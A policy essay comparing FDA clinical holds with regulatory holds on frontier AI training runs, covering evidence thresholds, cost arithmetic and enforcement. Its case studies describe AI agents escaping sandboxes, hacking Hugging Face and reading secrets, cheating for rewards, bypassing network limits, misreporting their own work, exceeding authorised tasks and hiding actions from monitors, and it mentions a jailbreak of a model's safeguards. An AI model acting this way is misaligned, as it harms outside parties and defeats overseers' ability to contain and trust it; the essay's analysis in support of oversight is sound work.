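If the regulator imposed a hold because the filing lacked information, the developer would only need to supply it, for example by testing the latest checkpoint and comparing the result with its forecast. The regulator should accept even a bad result as satisfying the hold, then decide separately whether the result justifies a new one.

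If the containment failed, the developer would have to find the route that the model used, close it and look for others like it. Showing that the old attack no longer works proves little, so the repaired sandbox must withstand about 300 test attacks, as a new one would. If one attack succeeds, the developer needs 473 attacks in total, with no other success, to be as confident. Strictly, though, it should repair the new hole and start counting again, because the repair changes the sandbox that it tested.

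Bad behaviour is harder to correct. If a model has learned to hide its actions from a monitor, training it until the monitor finds nothing might only teach it to hide them better. The developer would have more convincing evidence if it found the training task that rewarded hiding, went back to a checkpoint from before that task, retrained without it and then found no hiding. The regulator or an outside evaluator should choose the final tests and keep them from the developer until the new training is finished, because the developer could otherwise train on them, even by accident.

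If the regulator stopped the run because the model had become too capable, the developer could correct the fault only by making a weaker model. To continue with the more capable one, it would have to show that its precautions were now strong enough. A drug sponsor in the same position may lower the dose or treat only patients who have no better option. The developer could offer to tighten security for the weights, remove the model's access to live tools and reduce the number of staff with access, with an outside evaluator confirming each change before training resumed.

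A regulator could lift a hold in stages, letting the run continue to the next checkpoint under the new precautions and requiring another set of tests there. Drug trials do this when they raise the dose one small group at a time. The developer would regain the use of its chips sooner, and the regulator would risk only a short stretch of training if the fix didn't work.

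## What evidence could justify stopping a run midway

When the FDA considers stopping a trial, the evidence is usually about a patient who has fallen ill. A regulator of training runs would more often have a log entry or a test score, and would have to work out what it might lead to. Drug trials are still worth looking at first, because doctors have often had late or ambiguous evidence even when they had patients to examine.

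### What doctors knew when three trials stopped

On 24 March 1993, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial with 15 outpatients of fialuridine, a promising drug against the liver infection hepatitis B. Animals had shown no liver damage at a hundred times the human dose, according to *TGN1412*, a review of the antibody disaster that also covers the fialuridine one. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 earlier patients had taken the drug for two to four weeks without liver damage.

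In June one of the 15 went into hospital with liver failure. The researchers told the others to stop taking the drug, but six of them became seriously ill over the next few weeks, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). Five patients died, and two survived only because of liver transplants. The drug had damaged their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that the first visible effects appeared after week 13. By then the other patients had already taken enough to harm them.

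Three patients in an earlier study had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis within six months of treatment. Because hepatitis B can itself cause fatal liver disease, investigators suspected the drug only when they went back over the cases.

Experts disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented the deaths. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel called them "an unavoidable accident", while the FDA warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules. The FDA thought following those rules could have led to more caution. The Institute of Medicine also judged the deaths unavoidable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable* (1995). It opposed an FDA plan to make sponsors report all serious reactions and deaths together every six months because, The Pharma Letter reports,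 it thought this would obstruct drug development for very ill patients, who often have such events. But a combined report might have led someone to compare the four earlier deaths.

AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trials raised the opposite problem, a possible false alarm. On 6 September 2020 the company paused its trials worldwide because a British volunteer had symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The British regulator let the trials resume six days later. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began, although both agencies were reviewing essentially the same illness.

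A rough calculation shows why they could reasonably differ. About 18,000 people had received study injections by then. If transverse myelitis strikes four people in a million each year, and the volunteers had been in the trials for two months on average, the expected number of chance cases was

18,000 × 0.000004 × (2 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.012.

One case was therefore surprising, but doctors would have paused the trials for many other rare illnesses too. With fifty equally rare illnesses, the chance of seeing at least one case of any of them is about 45 per cent. In 2022 European regulators listed transverse myelitis as a possible side effect of AstraZeneca's vaccine, with its frequency unknown, so whether the vaccine can cause it was never clearly settled. The longer American hold probably did Americans little harm, because two other vaccines became available there in December 2020 and AstraZeneca's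 never received US authorisation.

The 2025 hold on a gene therapy from Rocket Pharmaceuticals involved much graver evidence than the vaccine trial, but it was easier to resolve because the company could say what it would change. The therapy treats Danon disease, an inherited disorder that causes heart failure in young people. A patient in the trial developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from small blood vessels, and died after an infection. The FDA put the trial on hold on 23 May. Rocket had recently added a new immune-suppressing drug to the preparation for treatment, and this was an obvious possible cause. The FDA lifted the hold on 20 August, after the company had dropped the added drug and lowered the therapy's dose. Rocket also agreed to treat the next three patients one at a time, at least four weeks apart.

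### Five kinds of evidence about a run

Evidence of danger is strong if it turns up much more often in dangerous runs than in harmless ones. Suppose one run in ten is dangerous, meaning that it will do serious harm unless someone stops it. Suppose also that models escape their sandboxes in 60 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 60 dangerous and 45 harmless ones would then have an escape, so an escape would raise the chance that a run is dangerous from 10 to 57 per cent.

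Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs are dangerous, and that models exceed their instructions in 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Models would then exceed their instructions in 90 dangerous runs and 540 harmless ones, so seeing this behaviour would raise the chance that a run is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 14 per cent. If a regulator stopped every such run, about six in seven of the runs it stopped would be harmless.

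Nobody knows the real percentages, so the ranking below is a judgement based on how well a regulator could prove each fact, how much it reveals about danger, and how easily an innocent developer could clear itself.

| Rank | Evidence | Strength | Risk of false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False or incomplete filing | Easy to prove, and it removes the reason for thinking the run safe | Low for a false statement about a safeguard; high for missing paperwork |
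| 2 | Failure of containment or security | A recorded event, which proves that a safeguard doesn't work | Fairly low |
| 3 | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Repeatable tests, but harm still requires an escape, a theft or misuse | Moderate |
| 4 | Behaviour outside the authorised scope | Real acts, but often hard to interpret | High |
| 5 | A forecast alone | No event or measurement behind it | Very high, and hard to estimate |

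The first ground for stopping a run is **a false or incomplete filing**, even though it may reveal little about danger. If the safety case depends on the sandbox having no internet connection, and the sandbox has one, the regulator no longer has a reason to believe that the run is safe. The regulator doesn't need to predict what the model will do, and the developer can respond by supplying the facts. The rule should cover only statements that the safety case depends on, because almost every long document contains a mistake. A deliberate falsehood is worse than an omission because it casts doubt on the rest of the filing.

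**A failure of containment or security** means that a model got out of its sandbox or an outsider got into the developer's systems. If a model attacks its sandbox and fails, the attempt should instead count as behaviour outside the authorised scope, because the sandbox worked. Even a trivial breach, such as a single harmless web request through a misconfigured filter, gives the regulator good reason to stop the affected part of the run until the developer closes the gap. The next model to use that gap may do more with it. A suspected theft of weights deserves the fastest response, since nobody can recover the copies.

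Stopping a run because of **a dangerous capability without matching safeguards** requires evidence that the model can do something harmful and that the developer's safeguards are too weak for such a model. A test can give a false alarm by chance, but the developer can repeat an automated test within hours. A larger error is possible if the model does well on hacking puzzles but poorly on real systems. The developer can end the hold by improving its safeguards, without proving that the model is harmless. OpenAI's own hold on its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 worked in a similar way.

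**Behaviour outside the authorised scope** is common, and people often disagree about what the scope was. In a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet, including registering accounts with outside services. OpenAI notes that nobody had clearly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and that the institute considers this a possible cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Stopping a run for each one would make training impractical. A regulator should look for the rarer acts that are hard to explain innocently, such as disabling a monitor or hiding what the model has done, and for a rate of incidents that rises from one checkpoint to the next.

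A forecast alone is the weakest evidence for stopping a run because it usually applies equally to every run. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, relied partly on forecasts on 28 September 2026, when he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). His motion cited incidents and also quoted OpenAI's own people. Paul Christiano, a new board member, saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should train models only with a very strong case that people could keep control of them.

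These people are informed and are speaking against their company's commercial interest, so their warnings deserve weight. But the warnings are about the direction of the whole field. A judge who accepted them would have as much reason to stop a rival's run as OpenAI's, and little reason to stop a particular OpenAI run on a particular day. The court does not seem to have acted quickly. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no ruling.

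A forecast about one run is more useful. If a developer's scaling curve suggests the model will pass a dangerous threshold next week, the regulator can require a test at that point.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of models' hacking ability. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

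The most useful evidence for a regulator came earlier. The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The table's last column indicates whether a regulator with powers like the FDA's would have had grounds to act if someone had told it.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI knew | Grounds for a hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw forbidden access at about this time | Yes, on training that used the faulty service |
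| 27 June | Agents were using an internal software service to move through the research network | A security alert led staff to the evaluation; they let it continue | Yes, on the evaluation |
| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of that service | Responders found the takeover and shut the service down | Yes, and strong ones |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and agents were back online within a day | It had not noticed the new escape | Yes, but nobody could have reported it |
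| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It had not noticed | Too late to prevent the harm |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected the agents, traced the attack to them and disclosed it | Full awareness began on 20 July | Yes, to keep the model contained |

OpenAI therefore had evidence of a containment failure 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face's production servers began, but the evidence stayed with the people who had seen it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July takeover didn't know how significant the agents' communications were. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

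A report to a regulator would have helped only if it had come quickly. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have reported the 27 June alert as late as 12 July, the day after the intrusion into the production servers began. Under the same deadline, a report of the May sightings would have arrived a month before the intrusion began.

Stopping the evaluation on 5 July would have been enough only if the regulator had also been strict about restarting it. OpenAI closed the route it had found, rebuilt the service and removed the credentials that agents had shared. The agents then got out through another, previously unknown flaw. A regulator that lifted the hold because the first flaw was gone would have made the same mistake as OpenAI. Disconnecting the evaluation from any service that could reach the internet would probably have prevented the attack.

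A reviewer might also have questioned the design of the evaluation. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. During the incident, agents set up a message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they went on. The drug rules let regulators put a later-phase trial on hold if its protocol is badly designed. A test plan that gives persistent agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to stop has a comparable fault, although that is easier to see in hindsight.

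The training of the research model resembles the fialuridine case. OpenAI reviewed the records of a run that contributed to the model and found that its agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without permission more often as training went on. Some of them earned rewards after cheating, so training may have strengthened the habit. Each episode looked minor, but the accumulated effect was a model much more inclined to break out. OpenAI found the trend with monitors that it had improved after the attack, so a regulator who asked in June might have been shown data with no increase.

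Developers can undo damage to a model by returning to an earlier checkpoint, an option doctors did not have for fialuridine's victims, but this works only if someone can identify when the damage began.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June, which matters most for the question of a hold, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

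### The training run of 20 September

The next incident happened during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet, to find a blog author. It got through a gap in the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. After a test question worked, the agent sent 18 more, most containing clues from its task. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than the earlier ones.

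OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

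A regulator with powers like the FDA's would have had better grounds for a hold here than in any other 2026 case, though the incident did almost no harm. OpenAI's own safety case had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so the two highest-ranked kinds of evidence were present together. The automatic stop, one of the few safeguards against dangers nobody has listed, had also failed. By contrast, a regulator that had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties could hardly have acted on 18 questions to a chatbot.

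OpenAI also said that its reward signal had already penalised what the agent did, which undermines the easy explanation that training had failed to penalise such behaviour. Even so, the company decided not to resume training that model. By 25 September it had paused training and tool use for its most capable models more widely, and it restarted training on 1 October.

A regulator deciding whether to lift a hold at that point would have wanted outside evidence about the repairs. OpenAI said it had added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the escape. It also had teams of agents attack the new defences and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in its internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026),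 OpenAI said in October that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had a plausible case for resuming, but it supplied most of the evidence itself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Neither that article nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports when those results first appeared, so it's hard to say how long the company had known.

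OpenAI was right to stop the release on this evidence, but it would have been a weaker reason to stop a training run. The tests measured behaviour outside the authorised scope, and neither account reports that this model had harmed an outsider. Digital Trends also reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to encourage persistence while keeping a model within its limits. Some of the overreach may therefore have been a side effect of making the model more useful.

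A training regulator might reasonably have ordered a partial hold, barring the model from live tools until OpenAI found which part of the training caused the change. The dishonest reporting is the better ground for such an order, because a model that leaves things out of its account of its own work weakens every other safeguard that depends on that account. The evidence would have been even stronger if evaluators had found that the dishonest reporting became more frequent across checkpoints. A complete hold would have been harder to defend, because OpenAI wanted to investigate the fault and needed the model to do so.

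The three incidents mostly support putting containment failures above bad behaviour in tests. But the ranking assumes that someone recognises what the evidence shows. On 27 June the staff on call had a security alert traced to agents using a forbidden channel, and they treated it as an ordinary security event. A regulator's staff could do the same, especially if they received hundreds of similar reports a month.

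### When a hold is worth its cost

A regulator that has decided the evidence is genuine still has to ask whether stopping is worthwhile. A simple rule compares the expected harm that a hold prevents with the cost of the delay. It supports a hold if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ is the probability of harm if the run continues, p₁ is the probability if the regulator holds it and the developer makes repairs, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of delay.

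Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days costs $144 million at two dollars per chip per hour. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the hold breaks even when it lowers the probability of harm by $144 million ÷ $1 billion, or 14.4 percentage points. For a loss of $100 billion, 0.144 points is enough. Computing prices change, and newer chips cost more per hour, so the table shows other prices.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 30 days | Break-even fall, $1 billion loss | Break-even fall, $100 billion loss |
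|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $72 million | 7.2 points | 0.072 points |
| $2 | $144 million | 14.4 points | 0.144 points |
| $3 | $216 million | 21.6 points | 0.216 points |
| $4 | $288 million | 28.8 points | 0.288 points |

If the developer can use the chips for other work that is worth 80 per cent as much, the two-dollar hold costs $29 million, and it breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by 2.9 percentage points. But a hold may delay a product that would have earned hundreds of millions of dollars a month, or let a rival overtake the developer. The public may also wait longer for any benefits from the model.

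The value of a hold depends on how much it lowers the probability of harm, which may be only a little even when the danger is large. Suppose that a run has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss and that a 30-day hold costs $144 million. If the developer does nothing during the hold, the chance will still be 20 per cent when the run resumes, and the $144 million will have been wasted. If the developer uses the month to repair its sandbox and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the hold prevents an expected loss of $150 million, slightly more than it costs. This is a good reason to attach conditions to every hold order.

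The same arithmetic favours narrow holds. If the attack on Hugging Face cost everyone involved $100 million, stopping all 100,000 chips for 30 days would have cost more than the attack, so even a hold certain to prevent it would have failed the test. If the evaluation used 1,000 chips, stopping only the evaluation for 30 days would have cost $1.44 million and broken even by lowering the chance of the attack by 1.44 percentage points. After the 27 June alert, that hold would have been easy to justify.

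Comparing the cost of a stop with the harm it might prevent also favours fast, short stops. Had the automatic stop worked on 20 September, halting 100,000 chips for two and a half hours would have cost $500,000. With $1 billion at stake, the stop would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of harm by at least 0.05 percentage points. An automatic stop can therefore be worth its cost even if it triggers by mistake very often.

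A danger that is unlikely but very large can justify a full month. Suppose that a model has become good enough at biology to be worth stealing. At the current level of security, a thief has a 2 per cent chance of taking the weights during the rest of the run, and better security would cut this to 0.5 per cent. If one theft in five led to a disaster costing $100 billion, the hold would lower the probability of disaster by

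(2 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3 points,

which is worth $300 million, about twice the cost of the delay.

For ambiguous evidence, the best choice is often to test first. Take the earlier example in which a model exceeded its instructions and the chance that the run was dangerous rose to 14 per cent. If a dangerous run costs $1 billion, continuing has an expected cost of $140 million, and a 30-day hold that removes the danger costs $144 million. The two are nearly equal. A three-day pause for testing costs $14.4 million. With a perfect test, the regulator would order the long hold only in the 14 per cent of cases that need it:

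$14.4 million + 0.14 × $144 million ≈ $35 million.

If the test misses a fifth of dangerous runs and wrongly flags a tenth of harmless ones, the expected cost rises to about $71 million, including the cost of the runs it misses. That is still half the cost of either starting the long hold immediately or letting the run continue. The calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong during the three days, which is reasonable if the model isn't running.

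### Where the rule fails

The rule requires probabilities that nobody has. If the potential loss is $100 billion, a hold that costs $144 million breaks even when it lowers the probability of that loss by about 0.14 percentage points. No existing test can distinguish a run where a hold would lower the probability by 0.2 points from one where the reduction would be 0.1 points. Suppose that experts' estimates of the reduction range from 0.01 to 5 points. The expected benefit of a hold then ranges from $10 million to $5 billion, so whether it exceeds the cost depends on which expert the regulator believes.

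The rule can still be useful without an estimate of the risk. Officials can calculate what they would have to believe about the risk for a hold to make sense, then ask whether the evidence makes that belief reasonable. For containment failures, they could gradually replace guesses with records of how often sandboxes have failed and what happened afterwards. They would have much less evidence for forecasts of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

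The rule fails if a loss has no upper limit. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, the rule justifies any hold that reduces its probability at all, however large the losses the hold causes, and the regulator could never justify lifting it. But a developer could claim that a hold would raise the probability of extinction by letting a less careful rival build the same model first, and the rule would then forbid every hold. Both results depend on whether a hold slightly raises or lowers that probability, which nobody can measure.

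For such dangers, a fixed limit is probably better than weighing the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing. A legislature could decide that no run may continue unless the developer shows that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure, whatever harm the delay causes. Anthropic's idea that a safety case should conclude with an upper bound on that probability fits this approach. A fixed limit would still require probabilities, but the developer would have to supply and defend them, and vague fears about a rival would no longer be enough to outweigh the risk.

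Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because the rule treats the decision as one choice made on one day. In practice the regulator can wait for better evidence, which is sensible if any harm that happens in the meantime can be repaired. Another week of logs may be worth having if a model might be sending spam, but if someone may be copying the weights, that week could make any later hold useless. The fialuridine researchers stopped their trial as soon as they had clear evidence, but it was too late to prevent liver failure in seven patients.

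Adding the costs together also hides that the developer pays for the delay while strangers may suffer the harm. The developer can usually resume a run from its checkpoint, losing only time and money. That supports stopping a run on weaker evidence, but for shorter periods, when the possible harm is permanent. At two dollars per chip-hour, a three-day hold costs $14.4 million and breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $1 billion loss by 1.44 percentage points. The regulator could renew the hold only if the new tests, or the developer's failure to run them, justified it.

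## Whether a halt would be obeyed

A three-day hold helps only if the developer stops training and does not resume until the hold ends. Drug sponsors very rarely defy the FDA, although it has no staff in the hospitals where trials take place. They obey mostly for reasons that have little to do with the hold order itself.

### Why drug sponsors stop

The most obvious reason sponsors obey clinical holds is criminal law. An IND exempts a sponsor from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs, and a sponsor that keeps dosing volunteers during a hold loses that protection. A first offence can bring a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent to break the law. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a supermarket chain president's conviction under the same statute for a rat infestation in a company warehouse. Drug company executives therefore risk prosecution if they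 leave compliance with a hold to their subordinates.

Prosecutions are uncommon, though, and sponsors probably worry more about the FDA's next decision. The company with the blood-pressure pill earns nothing from it until the FDA approves it, and data gathered in violation of a hold would be a poor basis for an application. Even very profitable companies need to stay on good terms with the agency for the sake of future drugs, because new products earn more than old ones, partly thanks to patents, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. A good reputation can also shorten the review, and a bad one can be ruinous. In 1991, after some makers of generic drugs had submitted false data and bribed FDA staff, the agency adopted a policy for companies with a pattern of fraud, under which it sets aside their applications until they show that their data are reliable.

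A sponsor that defied a hold would also need other people to go along with it. Hospital pharmacists dispense the drug, doctors examine the volunteers, and the ethics board can suspend the trial on its own authority. A doctor who repeatedly breaks the rules can lose the right to test drugs, and few would risk that to keep a sponsor on schedule.

These pressures weaken when a researcher does not need hospitals. In 2016 William Halford of Southern Illinois University tested an experimental herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, with no oversight from the FDA or an ethics board, as Kaiser Health News reported the following year. Investors still put millions of dollars into his company.

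### Leverage without a release decision

Even if a statute made it illegal to break a training hold, an American regulator would have no power over the model's release to use as leverage. AI developers depend on new products even more than drug companies do, because a model can lose its lead within weeks and no patent protects its position. A veto over release would therefore give a regulator at least as much influence as the FDA has. Without a veto, the regulator would still receive repeated filings from the same few developers and could review a developer's next filing more sceptically after a breach, but at worst this would delay the start of the next run.

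A hold that also covers deployment would restore some of the missing leverage. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer that finished a run in defiance of an order covering deployment couldn't lawfully sell the model or any model distilled from it. But a ban on sales wouldn't discourage a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

The rest of the pressure to obey a halt would have to come from penalties. The table compares what a developer earns in a day with the largest daily fines in the two House bills, which are $10 million under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act.

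| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $10 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 730% | 1,460% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 73% | 146% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| $100 billion | $274 million | 3.7% | 7.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so they belong in the lower half of the table. A fine large enough to ruin a small company would cost either of them only a few hours' revenue.

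The fine might be too small to make obeying a hold cheaper than ignoring it. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has ten days of training left and expects the new model to raise its sales by 10 per cent, or $13.7 million a day. Obeying a 30-day hold would lose it about $411 million in sales. Ignoring the hold would cost it at most $10 million a day in fines, or $300 million over ten days of training and 20 days of selling the model. Fines apply to each violation, so a strict official might reach a larger total by counting several. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in Europe, would solve the problem more simply because it grows with the company.

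The threat of prison would probably deter a large developer more than any of these fines. The FRONTIER Act allows sentences of up to ten years for a wilful breach. A run on 100,000 chips needs many engineers to keep it going, and each of them would have to risk prosecution to protect the company's release date.

### Stopping and staying stopped

Pausing a training run is technically easy. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a pause loses at most an hour of work, worth $200,000 for 100,000 chips at two dollars per chip per hour. The developer can restart from the last checkpoint weeks later.

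For the same reason, it can restart somewhere else. Take a model with 500 billion parameters. Training software commonly stores two running averages alongside each parameter, and at four bytes a number the checkpoint takes

500 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 6 terabytes.

A training checkpoint of about 6 terabytes fits on one large hard drive, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy it to another site in about eight minutes. The other site would also need enough chips, the training data and the software, which a company with several datacentres has. The company could then continue a halted run there, whereas a drug sponsor that wanted to continue a trial in secret would have to move the patients.

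Moving a half-trained model can also make it more dangerous. OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. A copy that leaks during a hold could therefore be less safe than the finished model.

### Checking that the run has not moved

A regulator could look for a hidden continuation in several ways, none of which is sufficient alone.

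| Method | What it can show | How a developer could get round it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site records | Which jobs ran on which chips | Omit or mislabel a job | Companies keep them; no agreed format or routine outside check |
| Power use | Whether a site has gone quiet | Give the chips other work | Meters are standard; telling jobs apart is still research |
| Chip monitoring | Where a chip is, and perhaps what kind of job it runs | Tamper with chips or use unmonitored ones | Location checks are starting; checks on the work itself are experimental |
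| Cloud reports | Who rents a very large cluster | Own the chips, or split the job among providers | Feasible from billing data; no general US duty to report training |
| Whistleblowers | What the staff know | Keep the team small and loyal | Works now, with uneven legal protection |

Electricity use is hard to hide, so a meter would show whether a whole site had shut down. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 150 megawatts, as much as more than a hundred thousand American homes. A hold costs the developer far less if it can give its chips other work, but the site then uses much the same amount of electricity whether or not the developer is obeying, which makes this kind of hold one of the hardest to verify.

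Pre-training has a recognisable physical pattern. Thousands of chips exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together and the network between them stays busy. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Physical signals are therefore least informative at the stage where a regulator is most likely to want a hold.

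Site records can help by accounting for every chip-hour, but even small gaps matter when a developer has many chips. If a developer has 500,000 chips and its records account for 97 per cent of their time, the remaining 3 per cent is equivalent to 15,000 chips running full time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days, roughly a quarter of the compute used for reinforcement learning in the earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter model.

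The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter check in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a full record of its training steps. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether each led from one fingerprint to the next. The method would expose false records, but it requires access to secret data and weights, and chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation. Nobody is known to have used it on a frontier run.

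Chip monitoring has advanced mainly because of smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, and that members of Congress want to add parts of the Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks, to the annual defence bill. A location check can show that a chip is where its owner claims, but not what it is computing.

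According to the same roundup, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one company, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department. An investigation that slow couldn't enforce an order that lasts days.

A datacentre operator that notices an unreported run would also have to tell the regulator. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later. Cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so they profit when their customers train quickly. A law could reduce this conflict by making the provider liable too if it knowingly ran a job under a hold.

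Whistleblowers are probably the best check on a hidden run, because staff know what the chips are doing. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Rewards could also encourage reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Under a similar scheme, someone who exposed ten days of illegal training could receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine. Staff who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October may still hesitate to report, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

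### The June 2026 suspension

The strongest evidence that a developer would obey an order comes from the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the models' release. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

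Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it, although it thought the order was mistaken. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic believed it was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to find software flaws, but many weaker models could find the same ones. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new models.

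Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses more harmless requests, and the Commerce Department's testers examined the safeguards. On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for government tests.

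This quick, broad compliance with an unexplained order weakens the view that developers would simply ignore a hold. But the government had unusual advantages. Any foreign customer could have shown that the models still worked, and breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic was already suing over its label as a supply chain risk, which suggests that a developer willing to sue may still find open disobedience too risky. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), relying on other outlets, reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, though another judge later suspended it.

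The order restricted access but not training, so Anthropic could have continued training a successor on every chip it had. The part that applied inside the company, the bar on its foreign employees, was the hardest for outsiders to check. The episode also did not test a procedure for release, because the company and the government settled the terms in private talks.

### Pauses that developers chose

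No government has yet ordered a frontier developer to stop a training run midway, so evidence about stopping comes from companies that did so voluntarily. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's pause in August was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

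OpenAI also paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standard, as its own framework required, and moved safety research to the stricter environments first. A regulator writing a partial hold could give safety research the same priority, since a hold that stops the research needed to lift it would last longer than necessary.

The August pause shows that a leading developer can stop important training for two weeks and stay in business. But OpenAI hadn't started its largest run, so delaying that run was more like the FDA blocking a proposed trial than stopping one under way.

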